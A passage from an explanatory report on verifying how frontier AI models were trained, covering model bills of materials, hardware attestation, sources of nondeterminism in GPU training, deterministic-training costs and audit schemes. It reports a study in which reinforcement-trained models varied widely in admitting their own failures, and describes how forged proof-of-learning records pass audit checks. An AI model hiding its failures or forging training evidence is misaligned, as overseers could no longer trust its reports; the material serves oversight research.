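4. The TPM issues a certificate that covers the software, the inputs and the weights. A verifier who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

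If the hardware is sound, the certificate is evidence that a particular machine produced these weights from these inputs. This would stop a developer from training on one dataset and listing another, which an ordinary signature does not do. The verifier has to trust the TPM and its manufacturer instead of the developer's word.

The prototype had serious limits. It covered only fine-tuning, so a certificate would not show how the developer had trained the base model. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data publicly available online, which ruled out the confidential data that frontier developers most want to protect. No third party had audited it, and its robustness was untested.

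Aguirre and Millet also overstate what AICert could do. They write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later acknowledge that the project had not dealt with detecting poisoned models or datasets.

The planned next step was to support Azure's confidential-computing GPUs, which can protect data while processing it. Official guidance has so far been simpler. The G7 list includes the AIBOM author's signature but no hardware evidence that training took place as described.

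### What incomplete lists are good for

Suppose researchers find stolen medical records in a popular training dataset, and its publisher withdraws it. Without AIBOMs, a hospital that uses ten AI products would have to ask ten suppliers whether they had used the dataset, and some might not know. AIBOMs would let the hospital search for the dataset's name or hash. It could also use the lineage entries to find products whose developers never used the dataset themselves but fine-tuned a model trained on it.

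This would be useful even if only half of the suppliers kept good lists, because the hospital could act on every match straight away. But it could not assume that the other products were safe unless someone had checked that their lists were complete. For the same reason, an AIBOM is more useful for tracing a known problem than for supporting a claim like "We used no documents from this list to train the model."

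The lists don't have to be public for this to work. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large customers start by requiring suppliers to keep track of their models and datasets internally and to answer questions about them. The payment-card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of certain software components without prescribing its format. But customers must take the supplier's word that the records exist and are good enough. Publishing a commitment to the records when they are made would at least keep the supplier from quietly rewriting them after a problem came to light.

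## Why do two identical training runs give different weights?

Even if a developer keeps perfect records, rounding can make a rerun give different weights. Computers round numbers when they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total.

### A sum that depends on its order

Many models train in a 16-bit number format called BF16. As Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, describe it, the format has one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. That is enough to represent every whole number up to 256, but only every second one from 256 to 512. Adding 256, 1 and 1 can therefore give two different answers:

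- **(256 + 1) + 1 = 256.** The exact value of 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. The same thing happens with the other 1.
- **256 + (1 + 1) = 258.** The two ones make 2, and BF16 can represent 258 exactly.

Chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, which makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact answer of zero.

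A training step contains a vast number of sums. For each weight, the program computes a gradient, which indicates how changing that weight would change the model's error, by adding up contributions from every example in the batch. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), which divide a large sum among thousands of threads running at the same time and then combine the partial sums. The total can therefore depend on how the GPU divided the work and, in some programs, on which thread finished first.

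### From a single chip to the whole cluster

GPUs can repeat a calculation exactly. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. Most kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, add their partial sums in a fixed order. In a language model, this is normally true of every kernel in the forward pass, which computes the predictions.

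The backward pass, which computes the gradients, is less consistent between runs. Some of its kernels use atomic additions, which let many threads add to the same number in memory without overwriting each other. The threads add in whatever order they arrive, so the total can change from run to run. A widely used kernel for attention, the part of the network that relates each word to the others, uses atomic additions. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer of the 1.6-trillion-weight model V4-Pro, also describes a race between chips that write gradients into the same area of another chip's memory.

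Matrix multiplication can also change the order of additions. If the matrices are too small to use the whole chip, a kernel may split each sum across several cores. This choice depends on the batch size, so the result for one example can depend on how many others the chip processes with it. Engineers call a kernel without this problem batch-invariant. A verifier with fewer chips than the developer might put more examples on each one, and this alone could change the weights.

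Developers often don't choose the kernel. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's cuBLAS library picks one based on the dimensions of the matrices, using unpublished rules. Other software includes an autotuner, which times many versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. These versions may add numbers in different orders, and a small fluctuation in timing could change which one it keeps. A driver update can also change the bits of the result, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of compiling when the program loads.

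The chips must then combine their gradients. In a common method, they form a ring, and each chip adds its gradients to a partial sum and passes the result to the next chip. Changing the number of chips or their positions in the ring changes the order of addition.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding difference into a larger one. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router scores the experts for each word or word fragment and sends it to the few with the highest scores. If two experts' scores are almost equal, a difference in the last bit of a score can send the word to another expert, which has different weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions this sensitivity in finished models, and the same routing takes place during training.

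Data loading can also make runs differ, even with the same seed. If several loading processes work in parallel and the program takes whichever batch is ready first, the order of the data can vary.

Badash and colleagues illustrate the effect of changing chips with a short sum whose exact answer is 0.002:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

Different chips can give different results for the same calculation. In one case, Nvidia's A100 gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that training runs on three types of Nvidia GPU diverged even with the same seed, the same software version and the software's deterministic settings switched on (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*).

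### Broken chips and changing clusters

Large clusters also break down at times that no random seed controls. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware failures caused 78% of them.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faulty GPU memory was the most common cause. On 100,000 GPUs, the team expects a failure every 18 minutes. Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory.

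A restart doesn't have to change the weights. If the checkpoint includes the states of the optimizer and random-number generator and the position in the data, a deterministic program can repeat the lost steps exactly on the same set-up. But a restart may use a different set-up. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved only 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. Healthy replacement hardware of the same type should give the same bits, but a cluster of a different size may not.

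Developers now deliberately change the size of the cluster during training. Restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes about 10 minutes, so if Meta did this after every failure, with one every 18 minutes, it would spend less than half its time training. Salpekar and colleagues instead divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group drops out and the others keep training. Training steps use less data until the group returns, and the group later works through the batches it missed. The data in each step therefore depends on which chips failed and when. Google's system for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also keeps training on fewer chips after a local failure.

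Meta's team concluded from experiments on 256 GPUs that these interruptions do not significantly affect the final model's quality. That may satisfy a developer, but a verifier who wants to reproduce the same weights would need to know which groups contributed to every step.

### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models, Google said it expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to it.

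In the newer Meta job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical problems, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

Smaller errors are harder to notice. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in an H100 chip and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs. Training generally withstood infrequent faults, but faults in certain circuits or number formats could ruin a run even at moderate rates. The harmless faults complicate verification because the developer has little reason to look for them. A verifier who re-runs a corrupted step on a fault-free chip will get different weights, even if the developer was honest. A dishonest developer could also blame a mismatch on a faulty chip.

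### Engineers change the run

Manual interventions like those in Meta's OPT-175B run are still common. *MoFa* (2025) lists adjusting settings and reallocating machines among the ordinary reasons for interrupting a large run. In Google's *Gemini 2.5* run, about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging.

Chance can affect whether engineers need to intervene. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examined training on data with deliberately added noise. In one set of four runs that differed only in their seeds, two became unstable. An engineer would probably have rolled back those two, perhaps skipping some data, and left the others alone. A small numerical difference could therefore lead to a different human decision, and then to a much larger difference between the models.

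### How a last-bit difference grows

Suppose two runs differ in the last bit of one gradient. After the update, one weight differs very slightly between the runs. The next forward pass uses that weight, so the predictions differ slightly, and so do the gradients of most other weights. Each later update starts from weights that already differ because of earlier updates.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this in models with about a billion weights. They started three runs from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings, but left the software's deterministic settings off. They measured the distance between two runs relative to the overall size of the weights, a scale on which two unrelated sets of weights of equal size are about 1.41 apart.

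Nearly every group of weights differed after the first step, though the runs were only 0.0000025 apart. By step 100, the distance was about 0.02, whether or not the runs shared a server. The researchers also repeated a published run in full, using the same seed but different hardware and software. After 69,369 steps, the repeat was 1.34 from the original, while published runs with different seeds were 1.42 apart. Using the same seed made very little difference to how far apart the final weights were.

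The difference appeared later in the training logs, which recorded the average prediction error to four digits. These digits first disagreed somewhere between steps 7 and 26, so a verifier who compared only the logs would have thought the early steps matched.

Even a deterministic program can amplify a tiny difference. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied partly trained networks, changed each copy slightly, and trained the original and the copy with exactly the same data and random draws. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the two networks diverge. The same change had much less effect later. Unlike small differences in a chaotic system such as the weather, the distance between the networks didn't grow exponentially. Pretrained networks were much more stable than new ones, although further pretraining sometimes made language models less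 stable.

Removing only some of the randomness therefore helps very little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models that differed in both starting weights and data order, five that differed only in starting weights, and five that differed only in data order. Varying either one alone produced about nine-tenths as much spread in final error as varying both. These estimates are rough because each set had only five models, but they suggest that a developer who fixes the seed and leaves one atomic addition in place may still get almost the full variation between runs.

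### Similar scores, different behaviour

The distance between two models' weights can exaggerate how differently they behave, because a network can compute the same function with its units in a different order. Average scores often differ little between runs, as the earlier benchmark results from repeated training showed. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy and still give very different predictions on individual examples.

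Which harmful prompts a model refuses also depends on its particular pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took 75 pretrained models, made from 25 datasets with three seeds each, and gave every one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Among the resulting 150 models, two that shared a pretraining run refused almost the same prompts. Models from separate runs on the same data agreed noticeably less, and only a little more than models pretrained on different data. Repeating a pretraining run from its original seed barely improved the agreement. The choice of data strongly affected how often models refused overall.

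In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences in how honest models were about their own failures. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers but not for admitting failure. Across 20 runs with different seeds, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

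The researchers then kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how many examples the chip processed at once. In exact arithmetic, this would not have changed the updates. With rounding, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85% across six set-ups, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%. As a control, they repeated one set-up five times, and the results matched bit for bit.

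A separate test suggests that honesty varied so much more than skill because behaviour can drift when training doesn't specify it clearly. The researchers trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it. In later runs, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end.

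These are small models. Feng and colleagues also saw large differences among eight runs of a 32-billion-weight model, but there the share of puzzles solved varied considerably too. Nobody has published a comparable set of repeated runs for a frontier model.

Still, the results are a further reason not to rely on matching averages. If a developer claims that its released model admits mistakes, a verifier has to test that model or an exact copy. A developer that claims its training method reliably produces such models should show results from several runs.

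### Which causes can a developer deal with?

| Cause | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Atomic additions and races between chips | Remove them by fixing the order of addition |
| Split multiplications and automatic kernel selection | Fix the choice of kernel, or record it |
| Order of combining gradients | Fix the order and record how many chips took part |
| Expert routing | Remove the rounding differences that change it |
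| Seeds and data order | Record them |
| Failures, restarts and changes in cluster size | Record which chips and data contributed to each step |
| Changes by engineers | Record each change and the step at which it took effect |
| Chip type and software version | Record them, then use the same ones or imitate their rounding |
| Unnoticed silent corruption | No complete remedy |

Two large developers have already removed much of the variation that comes from software. DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for V4. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes deterministic computation and communication throughout training on tens of thousands of chips. Engineers could re-run any step and get the same prediction error, bit for bit.

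Differences between chips are harder to remove, but a developer can record enough to reproduce some of them. Srivastava and colleagues had the original trainer log which way it rounded certain borderline results, so that an auditor with another type of GPU could copy those choices. This gave identical weights, though the largest model they tested had only 117 million parameters. Badash and colleagues used an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips.

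Records only help if they are complete. If an engineer forgets to log one skipped batch, or the developer doesn't record the driver version, a verifier may be unable to repeat the run, even though both details could have been recorded.

Silent corruption is different because the developer can't record an error that it doesn't know about. Removing the other causes makes such errors easier to find, because two healthy chips should then give exactly the same answer and any disagreement points to a fault. Meta runs the same deterministic training on different servers to find faulty ones, and Google replays suspicious steps. But neither method checks every calculation in a run, and the published corruption rates count only the cases that engineers noticed.

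## Can a frontier training run be made to repeat exactly, and what does it cost?

Developers can already remove the randomness from very large training runs, except for any caused by undetected hardware faults. DeepSeek gives a detailed account in its report on V4-Pro, a model it trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek estimates that the model was three to six months behind the best ones, which makes it a frontier model under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

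### How DeepSeek made V4's training deterministic

The difficulty is to fix the order of every addition without leaving many of a GPU's processors idle.

DeepSeek replaced atomic additions in the backward pass through attention by giving each processor its own memory buffer, then adding up the buffers in a fixed order. If processors 1, 2 and 3 contribute a, b and c, the program always calculates (a + b) + c, even when processor 3 finishes first.

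The experts needed a different solution because V4 spreads them over many chips, which can write gradients into the same buffer in a different order each run. DeepSeek's software works out the order of the tokens on each sending chip beforehand and reserves a separate part of the buffer for each sender.

One matrix multiplication in the connections between V4's layers has an output only 24 numbers wide, so with small batches several processors have to split each sum between them. DeepSeek stores the partial sums separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

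Before V4's chips combine the experts' gradients, the software rounds them to 16 bits, up or down at random, so an exact rerun would need the same random draws. The chips then exchange pieces of the gradients, and each chip adds its pieces locally in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek chose this method to limit rounding errors, but a local sum is also easier to keep in a fixed order than a total passed around a ring.

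DeepSeek did all this mainly so that its engineers could repeat a step when the training error suddenly jumped, get the same numbers and trace the cause. The company also wanted later training to be numerically consistent with pretraining. It calls the slowdown "minimal" but gives no figure.

The V4 report doesn't describe anyone outside DeepSeek repeating even one training step. Outsiders can download the finished weights, but Donaghy and colleagues group DeepSeek with developers that keep some of their data and methods private. V4 is good evidence that deterministic training is practical for a developer at this scale, but much weaker evidence that a verifier could use it.

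### Measured costs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much deterministic settings slow training, as part of a design for cryptographic proofs of training. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips, with and without those settings.

| Length of each text, in tokens | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
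|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention, which on its own took 23% to 82% longer. Matrix multiplications added only about 0.8%, and communication between the chips added almost nothing. The slowdown grew with the length of the text, so developers who train on very long documents could see a larger slowdown than these totals suggest.

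The deterministic attention kernel is slow because its processors must add their contributions to a shared total in a fixed order, so a processor that finishes early has to wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the backward-pass speed of a newer kernel, FlashAttention-3, by up to 37.9%, which means the same work took up to about 61% longer.

The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company ByteDance, reduced the waiting by rearranging the work. Suppose four processors each have to add to totals 1, 2, 3 and 4. If they all start with total 1, three have to wait. If each starts with a different total and then moves to the next, returning to 1 after 4, no two need the same total at the same time. The order of addition is still fixed, so the result is the same every time.

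Most language models complicate this because each word can draw only on the words before it, so the processors have unequal amounts of work. Qiang and colleagues developed two versions for these models: one that pairs long jobs with short ones, and a simpler one that handles the blocks of text in reverse order. The simpler version was often faster in practice because the other ran out of the chip's fastest memory.

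The new schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if that gain applied to the worst case, the pass would take about a quarter longer than the nondeterministic version. For the combined forward and backward passes through a whole language model layer, the new schedules were 2% to 10% faster than the old deterministic kernel. The average gain across all the models tested was about 5%, which Qiang and colleagues say matches their experience training on thousands of GPUs.

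Communication can be a harder problem when developers split individual layers across chips, because the eight chips in a server then have to add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's fast method for this gave varying results for messages above 128 megabytes. The only two settings that kept the order of addition constant reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

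The effect on a whole training run is uncertain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the better of the two settings could make a step 6% to 10% longer. They expect the actual slowdown to be small in typical set-ups, since chips can communicate while they calculate, but they haven't tested this in a full run. They propose writing a special kernel for this one operation, which always involves the same eight chips and the same message sizes.

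They estimate that determinism would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million for a $100 million training run, assuming that percentages from eight chips carry over to many thousands. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar figure of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for training large models. Megatron Core's guarantee covers only repeated runs that divide the work between the chips in the same way, and a verifier with a smaller cluster would have to divide it differently.

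These overheads apply to the original run, and a full repeat would add to them. But the few percent of overhead also gives the developer easier debugging, even if nobody ever verifies the run.

### Batch invariance and reinforcement learning

Developers usually run reinforcement learning with two programs, so it isn't enough for one program to give the same result twice. An inference engine generates rollouts, the outputs that training scores and learns from. A training engine then recalculates each token's probability.

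The update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is supposed to measure how much the model has changed since it produced the text. If the model hasn't changed, the ratio should be exactly 1. But if the inference engine calculates a probability of 0.300 and the training engine gets 0.303 because it rounds differently, the ratio is 1.01, and the training program adjusts the update for a change in the model that didn't happen.

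The inference engine's rounding depends on its batches, which change constantly as requests arrive and finish. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If a chip with two processors sums this row alone, it may give half to each and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If it sums four rows together, each processor can take whole rows, and the calculation becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order in both cases, although no single order is fastest for both.

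*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, with standard software, the training engine reproduced the inference engine's probabilities exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. The researchers then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using a recipe already known to collapse. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When both engines rounded identically, training remained stable to step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. This compares single runs of a fragile recipe, so it doesn't show how often mismatches ruin training in general.

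DeepSeek made its kernels batch-invariant for pretraining, later training and inference. It wrote two attention kernels for text generation. The first handles each text on a single processor, which is efficient while there are enough texts to fill the chip. When there are too few, the second spreads each text over several processors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library with its own matrix multiplication code, which doesn't split sums in most cases. It reports that this code is at least as fast as the usual split method in most major cases.

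Batch invariance could also help a verifier. To regenerate a rollout on ordinary software, the verifier would have to know every other request the chip was processing at each moment. With batch-invariant software and recorded random seeds, it can regenerate that rollout without the others. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 rollouts from each of three models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and every replay matched the original bit for bit under different batches.

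The slowdown from making computations repeat exactly has become much smaller in little over a year. Thinking Machines published its batch-invariant kernels in September 2025. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown of those kernels' matrix multiplications at about 20%. Other operations slow down too, and in Rhyner and colleagues' comparison, inference with the kernels took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long overall.

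SGLang and vLLM, two widely used inference engines, later added deterministic modes. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token in these modes as with standard settings. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut an engine's token throughput by up to 74%.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and controlling the batches. Most of these kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size while the model generates its answers. In one example, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding. Across several models, including one with 235 billion weights, padding produced 15% to 324% more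 output than batch-invariant kernels.

By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17%. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their software finds the few values that control this choice and fixes them in advance. These values have to suit the expected traffic. In one test, values tuned for another kind of traffic made the engine more than four times as slow. The outputs match only on the same type of chip, with the same software and settings.

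### Can different chips produce the same bits?

A verifier may not own the type of chip the developer used, especially if it checks the run years later. Even if two types of chip add numbers in the same order, they can round differently. Much of the difference arises in tensor cores, the circuits that GPUs use to multiply matrices, and Nvidia doesn't fully document how they round.

ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues built, does this arithmetic on the chip's general-purpose circuits instead of its tensor cores. Those circuits follow a public standard for each operation, and ReproFuse adds numbers in an order that depends only on the sizes of the matrices. Seven test multiplications gave identical bits on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. An earlier method, which used 32-bit arithmetic but left the order of addition to Nvidia's library, didn't give identical bits on all three chips in any of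 the seven tests.

ReproFuse is designed for running models and covers only their matrix multiplications. Attention and several other operations still use ordinary code, which could differ between chips. The approach would also slow training substantially, because Badash and colleagues note that tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose circuits for some calculations. The speed difference matters less when a model generates text, because the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory.

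Cooper and colleagues also found that some mismatches came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama 3.2's standard prompt contains the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. This alone could make the outputs of two GPUs differ on up to 37.6% of prompts.

RepDL, a 2025 library, is meant to cover training as well. Yang and colleagues say it rounds every operation correctly and fixes the order of addition. According to Rhyner and colleagues' comparison, it only partly supports matching results across chips, was tested in 32-bit arithmetic, and has no published overhead. Neither account mentions a large model trained with it.

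RepOps has more evidence behind it. *Verde* (2025) introduced this library, which rewrites common operations so that every chip performs them in the same order, and Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B. Where chips behave differently, RepOps makes all of them behave like the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes Nvidia's chips do the same. Rhyner and colleagues report that training with RepOps takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to more than $500 million.

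Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, avoids rounding wherever it can. If a chip never rounds a sum, neither the order of addition nor the make of chip affects the result. CertiSum works with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a 32-bit running total can usually hold every intermediate result exactly. In one experiment, this was true for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. The software uses a quick test to confirm that no rounding can have occurred, and a slower, exact method for results that fail the test.

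CertiSum produced identical bits on AMD and Nvidia chips over 200 training steps, which fixing the order of operations alone would not have achieved. It was sometimes faster than ordinary 16-bit training despite its overhead, because it uses 4-bit arithmetic, which is fast. But a developer that trains in 16-bit numbers couldn't use it, and 200 steps is a very short run.

Hawkeye leaves the developer's training unchanged and has the auditor imitate the chip's arithmetic. Badash and colleagues worked out how tensor cores add numbers by giving them very large numbers that cancel out, mixed with very small ones. The small numbers remain in the sum if the chip adds the large ones together first, but rounding removes any small number added to a large one before the large ones cancel. After testing all possible groups of inputs, the researchers could reconstruct the order of addition and write a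 program that follows it on an ordinary processor. The auditor has to know which type of GPU the developer used.

The auditor also has to know how the software divided up each multiplication, and Nvidia doesn't publish the rules its cuBLAS library uses for this. Yang and colleagues inferred the rules from experiments and wrote open replacements whose results matched cuBLAS's bit for bit on three recent Nvidia chips, except where cuBLAS had a bug. Together, these two projects suggest that secrecy about chips and libraries need not prevent an exact check.

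| System | Chips with matching results | Largest computation shown | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReproFuse | Nvidia A100, L40S and H100 | Seven matrix multiplications, plus tests of models with 3 to 8 billion weights on one GPU, with attention outside the guarantee | None given for training; 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier method for inference |
| Hawkeye | Ordinary processors imitating three generations of Nvidia chips | A multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | None for the developer, but a slower replay for the auditor |
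| RepOps | Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | Pretraining of a model with 1.6 billion weights, which auditors can replay one step at a time | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time of 16-bit training |
| CertiSum | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 | 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights | 11.8% to 60.5% more time on larger inputs |

These are all far smaller than a frontier run. Hawkeye's largest multiplication takes about 140 billion operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for training the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly 300 trillion times as many. Hawkeye could be useful for checking small samples of a run, but nobody could use it to replay a whole run.

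### Has anyone rebuilt an open model exactly?

Fully open models should be the easiest to rebuild, because their developers publish the data and training recipe along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples. Someone with enough computing power could follow one of these recipes and get a similar model, but nobody appears to have rebuilt one bit for bit.

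Chang and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt, a full repeat of a published run, but they used different hardware and software and ended far from the original weights. More care in the rebuild can't fully solve this. If the original run used atomic additions, the chips added numbers in an order that no one recorded, so even the original developer couldn't repeat it exactly. A developer therefore has to decide before training starts whether to make the run deterministic.

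Other obstacles are legal and practical. Hatta points out that the code, data, software tools and hardware needed to reconstruct a model each face separate restrictions, and that no existing open-source framework removes them all. A single missing dataset prevents an exact rebuild, even if the kernels are deterministic.

The company TReqs is trying to find out how common such obstacles are. In its *Reproducible AI Initiative*, it rebuilds open models with its own tools, records where each input came from, and promises to publish failures as well as successes. The failures may be more useful, because they would show what developers forgot to release. But the initiative's stated aim is that others can re-run and verify its results, which is a weaker standard than identical weights.

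Donaghy and colleagues designed Open-1B for exact replay from the start. In most training software, changing the number of GPUs changes the order of the data. Open-1B's data form one numbered sequence, and adding or removing GPUs changes only which GPU loads each item. Training can therefore continue on a smaller cluster after a hardware failure, with the data in the same order. The design should work for any number of devices, although Rhyner and colleagues found no reported replay on a different number from the original run.

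The obstacle to a complete rebuild is the amount of computing it requires. Donaghy and colleagues say that replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they ask many volunteers to check individual steps. If every step matches and each begins where the previous one ended, the volunteers will together have reproduced the run. They would have to check every step, because a change to the weights could go unnoticed in a single unchecked one.

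Open-1B also has a thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Open-1B's method lets anyone with a suitable laptop check a step, but it makes training cost five to seven times as much as normal, so a frontier developer is very unlikely to adopt it. DeepSeek's kind of determinism is much cheaper, but to benefit from it, a verifier would probably need the same type of chip and access to the data and checkpoints.

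## How can an auditor check a run without repeating all of it?

An auditor can repeat a few short stretches of training between checkpoints, which takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. But the auditor has to choose the stretches well and know that the checkpoints came from the real run.

### Proof-of-learning and its failure

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early scheme of this kind. It was intended to prove who trained a model that someone may have stolen and to check work that a developer had handed out to strangers' computers, rather than to verify safety claims.

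During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The auditor then works as follows:

1. It checks that the starting weights are random, using a statistical test. In experiments, the weights of two image models stopped passing this test after about seven training steps and one step respectively, so a trainer could not pass off a partly trained model as a fresh start. If the trainer started from an existing model, it has to supply that model's record too.
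2. It loads a checkpoint, confirms that the data match their hash, and repeats the steps up to the next checkpoint.
3. It measures the distance between its own weights and the recorded ones, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a threshold.

To save computation, the auditor checks only the segments in which the weights changed most. Honest updates tend to be small, and a forger who joined two unrelated records would leave a noticeable jump in the weights.

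The segments have to be short because rounding differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image model and measured how far the repeat was from the original, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. This error grew from about 0.1% after one step to 96% after the whole run. The software's deterministic settings reduced the final error only to 57%.

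Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record for a finished model would take at least as much computing as training it. Other researchers soon disputed this. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original scheme, forged records that passed the check using much less computing than training would.

The threshold is one source of the problem, because nobody understands rounding noise well enough to set one that accepts honest work and rejects forgeries. A forger can therefore construct a record of training that never happened and keep every error small enough to pass. The rule for choosing segments is another weakness, because a forger who knows that the auditor will check the largest changes can influence which segments contain them.

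Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure method for checking a training run without repeating all of it until there is a better theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a method that resists forgery among the field's unsolved problems.

If an honest repeat always gives the same bits, the auditor needs no threshold and can reject any difference, so a forger can't pass off changes as noise. This makes deterministic training a security measure as well as a debugging aid. The auditor still has to choose segments at random so that a forger can't predict them.

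### The verification game

Suppose an auditor repeats a whole training run and gets different weights. The auditor accuses the trainer of cheating, the trainer says that the auditor made a mistake, and a court has no way to tell who is right without training the model a third time. Srivastava and colleagues adapted a method from blockchain research, called the verification game, that lets a judge with very little computing power decide:

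1. A client who suspects the trainer asks an auditor to investigate. The trainer gives the auditor the data, settings and random seeds.
2. The auditor trains the model again. Both parties hash their checkpoints at the same intervals and make the hashes the leaves of a Merkle tree.
3. They compare roots. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches and the trainer passes.
4. If the roots differ, the parties search down the tree for the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
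5. The judge loads the last checkpoint on which they agree, repeats the training up to the next one, and sees whose hash is correct.

Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the trainer secretly changed the data between the fifth and sixth. The parties' checkpoints will then differ from the sixth onwards. They first compare the hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4. These match, so the first difference must be in the second half. The hashes that cover checkpoints 5 and 6 don't match, so the first difference is in that pair. The hashes of checkpoint 5 match, so it must be at checkpoint 6. The search took three comparisons, and a million checkpoints would take about twenty.

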